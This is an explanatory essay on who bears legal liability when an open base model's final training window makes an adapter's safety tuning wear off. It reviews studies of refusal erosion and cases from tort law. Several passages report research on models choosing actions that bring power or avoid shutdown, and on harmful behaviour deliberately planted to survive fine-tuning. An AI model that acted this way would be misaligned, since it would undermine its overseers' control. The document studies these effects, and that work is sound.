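# Who is responsible when an open base model's hidden training history undermines downstream safety tuning

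## How a base model becomes a product, and what liability law asks

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its predictions depend on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Turning the program into a usable assistant takes several rounds of training, which different companies may carry out. A *base developer* trains a *base model* on a large body of text, before any tuning as an assistant. If the developer lets anyone download and alter the weights, the model is an *open-weight model*. An *adapter* then tunes that model and supplies it to customers as a product or part of one. The tuning usually includes *safety tuning*, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

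Experiments published in 2026 suggest that the base developer's choice of data can affect how well the adapter's safety tuning survives later training. When refusals weaken and someone gets hurt, each company can blame the other because both helped make the model. No court appears to have decided such a case, so lawyers have to reason from rules that courts made for trucks and medicines.

### From pretraining to the latest update

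*Pretraining* comes first and uses nearly all of the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data as well as its weights. The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by 50 or 100 billion tokens selected to help them handle long documents. For the larger model, these stages took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors, and all the tuning that followed took about nine days.

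Developers often call the middle stage *midtraining*, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the word has no standard definition. A more exact term here is the *final window*, which *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) uses for the last data a model trains on before instruction tuning begins. In that paper's experiments, the window held 500 million tokens, equal to between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the data the model had already trained on. The text changes in this window, but the training procedure stays the same.

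This data is less distinct from the tuning that follows than the definition implies. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into their midtraining data. The American developer Arcee AI writes in *Trinity Large*, the announcement of its 400-billion-parameter model, that most "base" releases contain some instruction data. An adapter who downloads a base model may therefore be starting with a model that has already had a little tuning.

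*Supervised fine-tuning* is the first stage meant specifically to turn the model into an assistant. The trainer collects requests with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Lu and colleagues used 100,000 such examples, including refusals of harmful requests that taught their models to refuse.

The next step is *preference tuning*, in which the trainer supplies a better and a worse answer to the same request, for many requests. A common method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one while limiting how far the model drifts from its fine-tuned version. *Reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones, can replace preference tuning or follow it. The rule may have nothing to do with safety; in one run by Lu and colleagues, it rewarded the model for finding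 the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Such training can still weaken the refusals that fine-tuning put in place. *Refusal erosion* is the share of harmful requests that the model refused before an update minus the share it refuses afterwards.

Training often continues after deployment. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, updates its model about every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it. The tests, which include Cursor's own coding benchmark, are meant to catch versions that have got worse. But a coding benchmark would not detect a loss of refusals, so a company updating its model this often would notice such a loss only if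 it also tested for refusals.

### Who does what, and what the adapter can see

With an open-weight model, the base developer usually controls everything up to and including the final window, and the adapter handles fine-tuning, preference or reinforcement training, deployment and updates. Other firms may work between the two or further downstream. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* distinguishes model providers, adapters, hosting services and application developers, and notes that one firm may fill several of these roles. Adapters are now a large group. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in *Economies of Open Intelligence* and found that organizations that compress, fine-tune or repackage other people's models had surged in popularity.

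Some adapters intervene at an earlier stage of training than this division of labour suggests. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on a large body of mostly code. It then did a short round of fine-tuning and a long one of reinforcement learning. The model's last pretraining data therefore came from Cursor. If an adapter had done the same, the base developer could fairly reply to any complaint about the final window of its pretraining that the adapter had since done more pretraining.

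Cursor's report also shows how a capable adapter chooses a base model. Cursor measured how well each candidate predicted the company's own code, how much it knew about coding and how well it kept track of changing states, and also considered how efficiently it would run. None of these criteria concerns refusals or how long they last. These priorities are understandable for a coding tool, but a base developer competing for Cursor's attention would have gained little from making refusals durable.

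A downloader receives the weights, a licence and usually a *model card*, a page of documentation. The card for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* lists the model's size, the number of training tokens (ten trillion), the learning rates, the hardware and benchmark scores. It recommends the model for fine-tuning, among other uses, and warns that it is "not aligned for safety". It also states that the developer used no instruction data, which is more than most cards disclose, but it doesn't break down the ten trillion tokens by subject or source.

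That gap is typical. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements about pretraining from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a regular survey of what AI companies disclose. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.19 requirements. The other 14, whose developers also share training data and code or enough information to reproduce them, averaged 16.07. All 41 described the stages of training, and 23 of the 27 open-weight releases gave the amount of data, but none of the 27 adequately described which subject areas the data came from. An adapter can therefore usually learn that a late stage took place, but not what was in it. Islam and Zaman scored documentation rather than practices, so a low score doesn't show that the data were bad.

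The trend is not towards openness. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases within model families and found that openness scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in six. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that adapters may lack the information they need to find and reduce the risks of their own changes, and that base developers cannot foresee every change others will make. A base developer that learns of a weakness after releasing a model's weights has few remedies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. OpenAI could withdraw a faulty update of GPT-4o because the model ran on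 its own servers, but it has no reliable way to stop people using copies of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

### What an injured person has to prove

*Tort law* governs compensation for wrongful harm, whether or not the parties had a contract. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges made much of it case by case. Two kinds of tort claim matter most here.

The first, *negligence*, concerns careless conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out its elements. The defendant must have owed the injured person a duty, normally one of reasonable care, and breached it. The injured person must have suffered a kind of damage that the law recognizes. The breach must also have caused that damage, meaning that the damage would not have happened without it (*but-for cause*) and that the connection was direct enough to justify liability (*proximate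 cause*). Proximate cause usually requires that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm.

Under *strict product liability*, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. They must show that the defendant sold the product and was in the business of selling such products, that the product was defective when it left the seller, and that the defect caused the injury. American courts moved to this standard in the 1960s. The classic statement of it is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, but the great majority of states have adopted this section, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open law textbook. Under section 402A, a seller is liable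 even if it took all possible care and the injured person never bought anything from it. But the product must reach the user "without substantial change". Safety tuning is arguably a substantial change to a base model, and special rules on components cover products that someone else builds on.

Strict product liability requires a defect as well as an injury. Open Casebook, a teaching text, gives the example of cars, which can injure people even when they work exactly as they should. Similarly, a harmful answer from a chatbot does not by itself prove a defect. The Restatement (Third) of 1998 divides defects into three kinds, and courts have widely adopted this classification.

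A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a jury had awarded $215,380 to the owner of a nearly new pickup truck whose rear axle assembly came apart. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that it must find a deviation from Ford's specifications or planned output. Without that requirement, the court reasoned, a jury might treat a design flaw as a manufacturing defect and never consider whether a safer design existed. If courts applied the test to models, a corrupted weights file would count as a manufacturing defect, but a final training window that the base developer chose on purpose would not, because every downloaded copy is what the developer meant to release.

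A product has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. For a base model, the alternative might be different text in the final window. A product has a *warning defect* if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them. Several states resist making the injured person prove an alternative design, and CALI's chapter calls that part of the Restatement controversial.

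Under these definitions, a product can be defective because the seller or "a predecessor in the commercial chain of distribution" could have used a better design or warning. A shop can therefore be liable for a flaw that the factory designed. If models count as products, an adapter may likewise have to compensate its user for a weakness it inherited, and then try to recover the money from the base developer.

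The second claim, the adapter's against the base developer, is for lost customers and the cost of retraining, whereas the user's is for bodily injury. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss. Such losses fall mainly under contract law, where the outcome depends on what the parties promised each other. Historically, even a buyer with a good contract claim over a defective product recovered only its repair or replacement, according to Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States*. An adapter that downloaded a free model may have no agreement with the base developer beyond the licence. Trinity-Large-TrueBase, for instance, is released under the Apache License 2.0, whose standard terms disclaim warranties.

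### A running example

Most of the chatbot lawsuits now before American courts do not raise the question of how to divide responsibility between a base model's developer and a separate company that adapts it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, all from a single week in October 2026. OpenAI trains, tunes and serves its own chatbot, so these complaints involve no separate adapter, and examining one's liability requires a hypothetical case.

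A base developer releases an open-weight model free of charge. Its model card lists size, licence and benchmark scores but does not mention the final window of training. An adapter downloads the model and fine-tunes it as a health and fitness assistant, including safety tuning. In the adapter's tests the assistant refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, as good a result as any on the market, and the adapter puts it on sale. Two months later the adapter runs a routine preference update to make the answers more helpful. The assistant now refuses only 65 of the same 100 requests. A user asks it for a dosing schedule for an unapproved slimming drug, a request it used to refuse. The assistant supplies the schedule, and the user ends up in hospital.

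Suppose also that experts later repeat the adapter's work on a base model that differs only in its final window, and 73 refusals remain. The numbers are made up, but the gap of eight is about what Lu and colleagues measured between two versions of one small model.

Much depends on what the base developer knew. It may never have tested how well safety tuning lasts on its model, or it may have tested, seen poor results and kept silent. It may instead have disclosed the contents of the final window, or the test results themselves, in a document that the adapter could have read. It may also have helped the adapter build the product, for example by advising on the fine-tuning. The two sides do sometimes have commercial dealings. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot describes Cursor's access to Kimi K2.5, through a hosting company, as part of "an authorized commercial partnership".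 This is a closer relationship than an anonymous download, though it falls some way short of joint engineering.

The adapter's conduct varies too. It may have repeated its refusal tests after the update, seen the figure of 65 and released the new version anyway. It may have tested only whether the answers had become more helpful, or not tested at all. In the last variant, the adapter sold the tuned model to a chain of gyms, which ran the update themselves by training the model further on their own customer conversations. The gyms knew even less about the base model than the adapter did.

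## What training history does to later safety tuning

The gap of eight refusals in the running example is based on an experiment by Lu and colleagues, which is the closest thing to direct evidence that a base developer's choice of data affects how much of an adapter's safety tuning survives.

### One model, six final windows

Lu and colleagues started from a partly trained version of OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. This version had seen about 49 billion tokens. They made six copies, or *branches*, and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a different source. Two branches got general web pages, chosen by different filters. One got web pages about mathematics, and another got synthetic educational text. A fifth got what the paper calls normative discourse, such as published rules for how models should behave, writing about AI alignment, and surveys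 of people's values. The last got safety text: harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

All six branches then went through identical fine-tuning, followed by a preference update on 60,000 pairs of answers, intended to make the branches more helpful. The researchers repeated the tuning and the tests three times with different random seeds. They did not repeat the window, so the error bars leave out any chance variation from that stage.

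In symbols, with *R* for the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, the refusal erosion of branch *c* is

*E*(*c*) = *R*(*c* after fine-tuning) − *R*(*c* after the update)

and its *protection* is *E*(web) − *E*(*c*), the number of points by which it lost less than the branch trained on ordinary web text. Final refusal rates alone would mislead, because a branch could finish higher simply by starting higher.

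After fine-tuning, the safety branch refused 88.2 per cent of harmful requests, averaged over three standard test sets, and the web branch refused 89.5 per cent, so the safety branch did not start higher. The two also scored within about a point of each other on general ability and instruction following. None of the other five branches differed significantly from the safety branch in refusals, although three runs per branch are enough to detect only fairly large differences. At this stage, an adapter would have had, if anything, a slight reason to choose the web branch over the safety branch.

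The preference update then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 points in the safety branch, leaving them at about 57 and 64 per cent. The gap between the branches varied widely by test set. It was 16.2 points on XSTest's unsafe prompts but only 3.3 on AdvBench, where both branches kept most of their refusals.

Reinforcement learning also reduced refusal more in the web branch than in the safety branch. In the run on greatest common divisors, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch, while both went from almost no correct answers to about 59 per cent. Since both branches learned the task equally well, the difference in refusal can't come from one having learned more.

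The researchers also tried a second arithmetic task, a different source of preferences and a second model family (Pythia). The table shows how many points refusal fell in each branch.

| Model and update | Web branch | Safety branch | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, preferences scored by AI | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |
| OLMo, preferences from human votes | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning on common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
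| OLMo, reinforcement learning on a number puzzle | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| Pythia, preferences scored by AI | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 |

The update with human votes was much shorter, with about 20,000 usable comparisons, and did less damage to either branch. Pythia showed the largest gap, but its branches were less evenly matched at the start. Before the update, the web branch refused 84.3 per cent of harmful requests and the safety branch refused 79.6 per cent. Afterwards, the web branch refused 59.0 per cent and the safety branch 69.1 per cent.

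### What the window contained, and when it came

Extra training on good text does not protect refusals in general, since the mathematics branch and the second web branch did no better than the first web branch. Copying the wording of refusals does not explain the effect either. The normative text contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, yet it helped slightly on two test sets and hurt on the third.

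The effect of the synthetic educational text is harder to explain. It protected refusals well on XSTest but weakly on AdvBench, and after the preference update that branch's overall refusal rate was statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch's. A base developer could therefore choose textbook-style material for reasons unrelated to safety and end up with more durable refusals. It would be hard to argue that the developer should have foreseen this, or that a competitor who chose other material should have known better.

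Timing mattered as much as content. Lu and colleagues trained two further branches on both the safety text and the second kind of web text, in opposite orders. When the safety text came last, the preference update lowered refusal by 2.6 points on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest. When it came first, the drops were 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points. So 500 million tokens of ordinary web text after the safety text removed most of its benefit. An adapter that continues pretraining before it fine-tunes, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, might likewise remove any protection the base developer had built in.

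*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how early to start safety material in larger models, whereas the order experiment tested what happens when such material stops. The disagreement between their results is therefore only apparent. Sam and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They began adding safety material, such as rewritten harmful passages and sample refusals, at the start of pretraining, after 20 per cent of it, after 60 per cent or not at all. In all three models that received the material, it continued to the end of pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics. With ordinary text generation, the model whose safety material began at the 20 per cent mark held up best.

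Lu and colleagues also tuned the original 49-billion-token model without any extra window. It lost 37.8 points of refusal, more than the web branch lost. The web text had therefore reduced the loss slightly, and the safety text had reduced it more. An injured person relying on this experiment would have to argue that the base developer should have used better text, because the results don't show that the developer put something harmful into the model. That argument resembles a claim of defective design more than one about a contaminated ingredient.

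### Where the effect weakens, and what it costs

The 500-million-token window made up about 1 per cent of the OLMo model's training up to that point. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on later copies of the model, where a window of the same size was a much smaller share of training. At 49 billion tokens the protection was 9.1 points (this series includes some test prompts that the main figures leave out). At 504 billion tokens it was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across runs, so it may have been zero. At 4 trillion tokens, where the window was just over 0.01 per cent of training, the protection was about 0.5 points.

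Shrinking the window on the early copy had a similar effect. Fifty million tokens still gave clear protection, but five million gave almost none, so the window's share of the training history seems to matter, not just the model's age.

The 4-trillion-token model also kept far more of its refusals, whatever its final window contained. After the preference update, its web branch still refused about 85 per cent of harmful requests, averaged over the three test sets, so its refusal rate fell by at most about 15 points. The rate fell by 32 points in the web branch of the model with less pretraining. Longer pretraining may make refusals more durable under this kind of update, in which case the final window would matter less for commercial models, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

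The safety branch's refusals were durable, but after the main update it also refused more harmless requests that looked risky. It had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to identify dangerous requests. Its general ability score was also 0.9 points lower. The extra refusals did not appear in the Pythia models, however, and nearly vanished with a gentler preference update on OLMo, so a developer may be able to avoid them.

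Lu and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 300 characters. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that this kind of phrase matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on each model's style. That could create a false gap between branches. To check, Lu and colleagues rescored the same text with WildGuard, a classifier that judges the meaning of a reply. It agreed with the phrase count on 97 to 99 per cent of replies and put the average protection at 8.2 points instead of 9.3, over a slightly wider group of test sets, so the gap in refusals is real.

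The gap in harm is much less certain. WildGuard's ratings of whether the replies were harmful showed at most a weak difference between the branches. One possible reason is that when a one-billion-parameter model stops refusing, its answers are often too poor to hurt anyone. For a court, this is perhaps the experiment's most important limit, because evidence of lost refusals doesn't show how often the resulting answers are as usable as the dosing schedule in the running example.

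### Stories about AI, and a result that cuts the other way

Safe behaviour involves more than refusing requests. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied which action a model picks when the wrong one would bring it power, resources or protection from shutdown. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on ordinary web text, including text about AI, and another on web text with most of the text about AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents described AI systems that misbehave for one model, and AI systems that behave well under pressure for the other. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference tuning, which included safety examples.

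The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the tuned model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The scenarios in these questions also appeared in the synthetic documents, so the model might only have learned the answers. But the figures were similar, at 7 and 31 per cent, on 1,503 questions with no matching documents.

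Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received the synthetic text only late in pretraining. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action on the questions with matching documents.

| Synthetic text | When added | Base model (%) | After tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7 | 33.5 |
| AI misbehaving | Throughout | 50.8 | 20.9 |
| AI misbehaving | During midtraining only | 67.2 | 42.3 |
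| AI misbehaving | After midtraining | 73.5 | 42.6 |
| AI behaving well | Throughout | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| AI behaving well | During midtraining only | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| AI behaving well | After midtraining | 0.9 | 9.4 |

The second row is evidence against inferring a bad product from bad training data. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining started out worse than the unfiltered baseline but ended up better after identical tuning. The lasting increases occurred only in the two versions first exposed to such text late in training, at about 500 million tokens each. The model that ended up better had the same amount during midtraining, on top of about five billion tokens earlier, or roughly eleven times as much in total.

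Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress with later tuning. They also report that the exposed model's rate of bad choices fell sharply soon after midtraining began, although the share of text about such behaviour in its data had not changed, and they have no clear explanation for the drop. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and they trained each version only once, so chance could account for some of the pattern. A lawyer who proved that a base developer had used a lot of alarming material would still have to prove how it affected the tuned model.

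This study is weaker evidence of a *hidden* difference than the OLMo experiment. The models already differed after tuning, and an adapter who asked the right questions would have seen the difference. Whether the law would call the weakness in the OLMo case a latent defect depends on whether an adapter could reasonably find it, which is harder to judge.

When Tice and colleagues trained the models further on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming examples, each model's rate of bad choices stayed roughly the same. But when they fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining mixtures gave consistent protection. A base developer could therefore truthfully say that its data made good behaviour more durable, even though an adapter could still destroy that behaviour by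 choosing examples carelessly.

Both studies concern the ordinary selection of training text, but someone can also plant harmful behaviour in a base model deliberately. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that such behaviour can survive later fine-tuning on clean data.

### Why tuning slips back

The best-known explanation for fragile safety tuning predates these experiments. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models have *elasticity*, a tendency under further training to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

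Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. The better a model predicts the next token, the fewer bits it needs to record it, so training a model on some data amounts to learning to compress that data. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, and it does best overall by favouring the largest body of text. Suppose that *D*₁ is the pretraining data, *D*₂ is the much smaller set of tuning data, and a trainer now adds a small amount of new data. Ji and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how the data are distributed, that the model's compression of both older sets gets worse, and that the damage to *D*₂ grows faster by a factor of order

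*k* = |*D*₁| / |*D*₂|

where the bars stand for the size of each set. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the tuning data, the model's fit to the tuning data deteriorates roughly a thousand times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiff one barely moves, and pretraining is the stiff spring.

Researchers fine-tuned models from the Llama family and saved copies along the way. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Returning a model to an earlier state was easier in all 27 comparisons, although in a few the difference was tiny. In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safe training behaved best at first, but their behaviour then worsened fastest and ended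 up worse than that of the others. After that early drop, the decline levelled off, as one would expect if the models had nearly returned to their starting point. The early drop was also steeper in larger models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in copies of one small model that had seen more pretraining data.

This explains why a thin layer of safety tuning might be fragile on any base model, but not why two base models that differ in the last 1 per cent of their data should lose different amounts of it. The theorem treats all the data as one pool, so their order makes no difference, whereas order made a large difference in the OLMo experiment. Elasticity also predicts faster losses after longer pretraining, yet the 4-trillion-token OLMo model kept most of its refusals. The two kinds of test are not directly comparable, because Ji and colleagues used deliberately unsafe examples to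 undo the tuning, while the OLMo updates were benign. Tice and colleagues looked for elasticity under benign training and didn't find it.

The examples used in the update also matter. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which extends the elasticity account, the strongest pull back towards pretraining comes from examples whose target answers differ most from the tuned model's own answers. The adapter usually chooses, or at least collects, those examples.

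Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account, in which the amount of pretraining data plays no direct part. They divide the effect of each training step into a driving force, which comes from the new examples, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's own current behaviour. Let *p* be the probability that the model will complete its answer safely. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound away from safety is proportional to

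*p* Σ*a*ᵢ² − (1 − *p*) Σ*b*ⱼ²

where the *a*ᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token in safe answers and the *b*ⱼ are the same for unsafe ones. A sum of squared probabilities is close to 1 when one token is almost certain and close to 0 when many are possible. So a model that nearly always refuses, and nearly always in the same words, feels a strong pull in the other direction. Their experiments with more and less varied tuning data were consistent with this. If they are right, an adapter that teaches refusals from a narrow set of examples creates part of its own problem.

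Huang and colleagues also found that models which had lost their safe behaviour relearned it faster than they had first learned it. Later training had hidden some of the earlier tuning without removing it. An adapter that notices a fall in refusals may therefore pay less to repair the model than it paid for the original tuning, which would affect how much it could claim from a base developer for retraining.

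None of these theories identifies what the safety text did to the OLMo model. Lu and colleagues checked whether the preference update had changed the safety branch less, but the weights of both branches changed by almost exactly the same amount. A search for a difference in the internal signal that other researchers have linked to refusal was inconclusive. An expert could tell a court that the final window made a difference in a controlled experiment, but could not explain how.

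The adapter's choice of safety tuning examples also affects the outcome. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that changing these examples could alter a later measure of harmfulness by up to about ten percentage points. That is at least as large as the effect of the final window in the main OLMo comparison.

### From small models to a commercial product

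The expert witness in the running example could say, with good support, that a final window of safety text can make refusals last better through a single later update. The evidence comes from experiments on one-billion-parameter models from two families, at an early point in their training and with a window of about 1 per cent of the data so far. The witness could add that the usual tests, run before the update, did not reveal the difference. Work on somewhat larger models supports the broader point that pretraining can affect how well safety tuning holds up. For example, *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that inserts short safety judgements throughout the pretraining text.

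The result can't be applied directly to the health assistant. The assistant's base model is probably many times larger than any of these models, and size could strengthen or weaken the effect. It was probably also trained on trillions of tokens, and the measured effect almost disappeared in that range. The effect might still persist, because commercial developers also use much larger late training stages. Olmo 3's midtraining stage, for example, was about 1.7 per cent as large as its pretraining. But Lu and colleagues did not test a window of that relative size on a fully trained model. A 1 per cent window on their 4-trillion-token model would have needed 40 billion tokens of safety text, and they had 219 million before repetition.

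The effect of repeated updates is also unknown. The experiments with OLMo and Pythia measured one update at a time, while a company like Cursor updates its model several times a day. Over hundreds of updates, the gap in refusals between two base models might widen, or both might end up refusing equally rarely. If both did, the base developer's choice would have affected only when the assistant became unsafe, and the injured user's claim might depend on the date of the conversation.

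## When a hidden weakness is a latent defect

If the user in the running example sues, their lawyer may call the base model's weakness a *latent defect*. This would mean that the model was already defective when the adapter received it, and that a reasonable inspection by the adapter would not have revealed the defect. Lu and colleagues found a difference that ordinary tests miss, which supports the second claim. Their experiments support the first claim less well, because the more fragile of their two main branches had simply finished its training on ordinary web text.

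### A term from the law of sale

Sales law distinguishes latent defects from *patent* ones, which a reasonable inspection would reveal. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American sales law, a buyer who examines the goods, or refuses to, loses the implied warranty for any defect that the examination should have revealed. Britain's Sale of Goods Act 1979 has a similar rule for buyers who do examine the goods.

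A seller is responsible for a latent defect even if nobody could have found it. In *Randall v Newson* (1877), a man bought a carriage pole that broke in use. The jury found that the pole was unfit but that the seller had not been careless. The English Court of Appeal held that the seller's implied promise of fitness covered even undiscoverable defects.

An adapter that downloads free weights under a licence that disclaims warranties may have no warranty to rely on. In a tort claim, showing that a defect was latent helps the claimant less than it would under a warranty. It prevents the base developer from blaming the adapter for failing to notice the defect, but the claimant still has to prove that the defect existed.

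Some of the lost refusals plainly don't come from a defect in the base model. The health assistant lost 30 refusals in the update, and it would have lost 22 of them even with the experts' alternative final window. If safety tuning loses that much on every available base model, the loss is an *inherent limitation* of the technique, much as knives go blunt with use. If the adapter caused the loss by choosing bad examples for the update, the fault arose after delivery, and the base developer can say that its model was delivered without it.

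Only the loss of the other eight refusals could reflect a latent defect in the base model. They disappeared two months after the adapter received the model, but that timing does not help the developer much, because the final window had shaped the weights before then.

### What kind of defect it could be

The claim is simplest if the base developer made a mistake. Suppose it planned to finish training on filtered web pages, but a script error fed the model forum posts full of dangerous medical advice. Under the test in *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, this would be a manufacturing defect, because the model departed from its intended design. The claimant would need the developer's plan and training logs to prove the departure, and would also have to show that the posts made refusals less durable. That can't safely be assumed, because in experiments by Tice and colleagues, one model trained on stories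 of misbehaving AI behaved better after tuning than the model trained on ordinary text.

An English court might classify the same mistake differently. In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), a Queen's Bench Division case about patients who caught hepatitis C from transfusions, Mr Justice Burton distinguished standard products, which perform as the producer intends, from non-standard ones. He suggested telling them apart by comparing the product with others of the same series. That comparison can identify an infected bag of blood among clean ones, but it can't reveal a mistake in a model's weights, because every copy is identical and contains the same mistake. A court would have to compare the model with the developer's plan instead.

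If the developer chose the window deliberately, the claimant would have to argue that the design was defective and, in many American states, propose a reasonable alternative. The obvious one is to fill the window with safety text. Lu and colleagues assembled theirs from existing research datasets on toxicity, ethics and harmful requests, and repeated it to fill the window. A single pass, which a small developer could afford, gave most of the protection. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, refusal fell by 35.3 points after one pass and 35.7 after the full window, while with web text it fell by 51.2.

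The developer's expert would reply that the alternative has drawbacks, including a slightly less capable model and, in the main experiment, more refusals of harmless requests. A more serious problem for the claimant is that the alternative did not work on the fully trained model. On that model, which had seen 4 trillion tokens, the safety branch scored 4 points below the web branch on XSTest and 1 point below it on BeaverTails, differences small enough to be chance. To prove a design defect in a commercial model, an expert would need to show the benefit on a model trained for about as long, with a window large enough to matter.

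The adapter also had an alternative. When Lu and colleagues cut the learning rate of the preference update by 60 per cent, so that each step changed the weights less, both branches lost fewer refusals, though the gap between them remained. A court weighing easy ways to prevent the injury might therefore consider the adapter's update before the base developer's data.

A claim about warnings needs less technical proof. The model card in the running example does not mention the final window or advise adapters to retest refusals after an update. Including that advice would have taken the developer almost no effort, and it would have been accurate whatever the model had been trained on. But it would have helped only adapters that did not already know that updates can weaken refusals. A warning that reported how much this model's refusals weakened in tests could have led even an expert adapter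 to choose another model, but the developer would first have had to run those tests.

### The ordinary branch as the fragile one

In the OLMo experiment, the fragile branch was the conventional one, and its web text had, if anything, made refusals slightly more durable. The experiment shows that a better model was possible, but not that this one was unacceptably bad, so a base developer who used similar text could fairly ask what standard its model had failed to meet.

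European law has no general requirement to prove an alternative design. Under the European directive of 1985, and the British Consumer Protection Act 1987 that implemented it, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The UK Supreme Court's *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics Ltd* (2022) concerned a metal-on-metal artificial hip implanted in Mr Hastings in 2009. The court held that no one could expect such a hip to be absolutely safe, but that it should be no worse than the existing hips of other materials that surgeons would otherwise have used. The only measure in dispute on appeal was the *revision rate*, the chance that a patient would need another operation to replace the hip within a given time.

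Mr Hastings lost because no reliable statistics showed that this hip's revision rate was out of line. He cited surgeons' concerns, but these were about metal-on-metal hips in general. He also cited the maker's withdrawal of the product, which was for commercial reasons, and safety notices from regulators and the maker, but the statistical evidence contradicted the figures behind the notices. He argued that the data were limited and the true rate might be higher, but he had the burden of proof.

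Refusal erosion could serve the same purpose in a claim about a base model as the revision rate. The claimant would need erosion figures for competing models, all put through the same tuning and the same update. General alarm about the safety of open-weight models would not substitute for those figures. Lu and colleagues' results would not either, because the study compared altered copies of one model rather than the models an adapter could have chosen.

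The Queen's Bench Division also accepted that a product can be compared with others on the market, and that its price is relevant to what people may expect. Under the 1985 directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one comes out later. If a rival releases a base model in 2027 on which safety tuning holds up better, that alone won't make a 2026 model defective, though it could raise the standard for models released afterwards.

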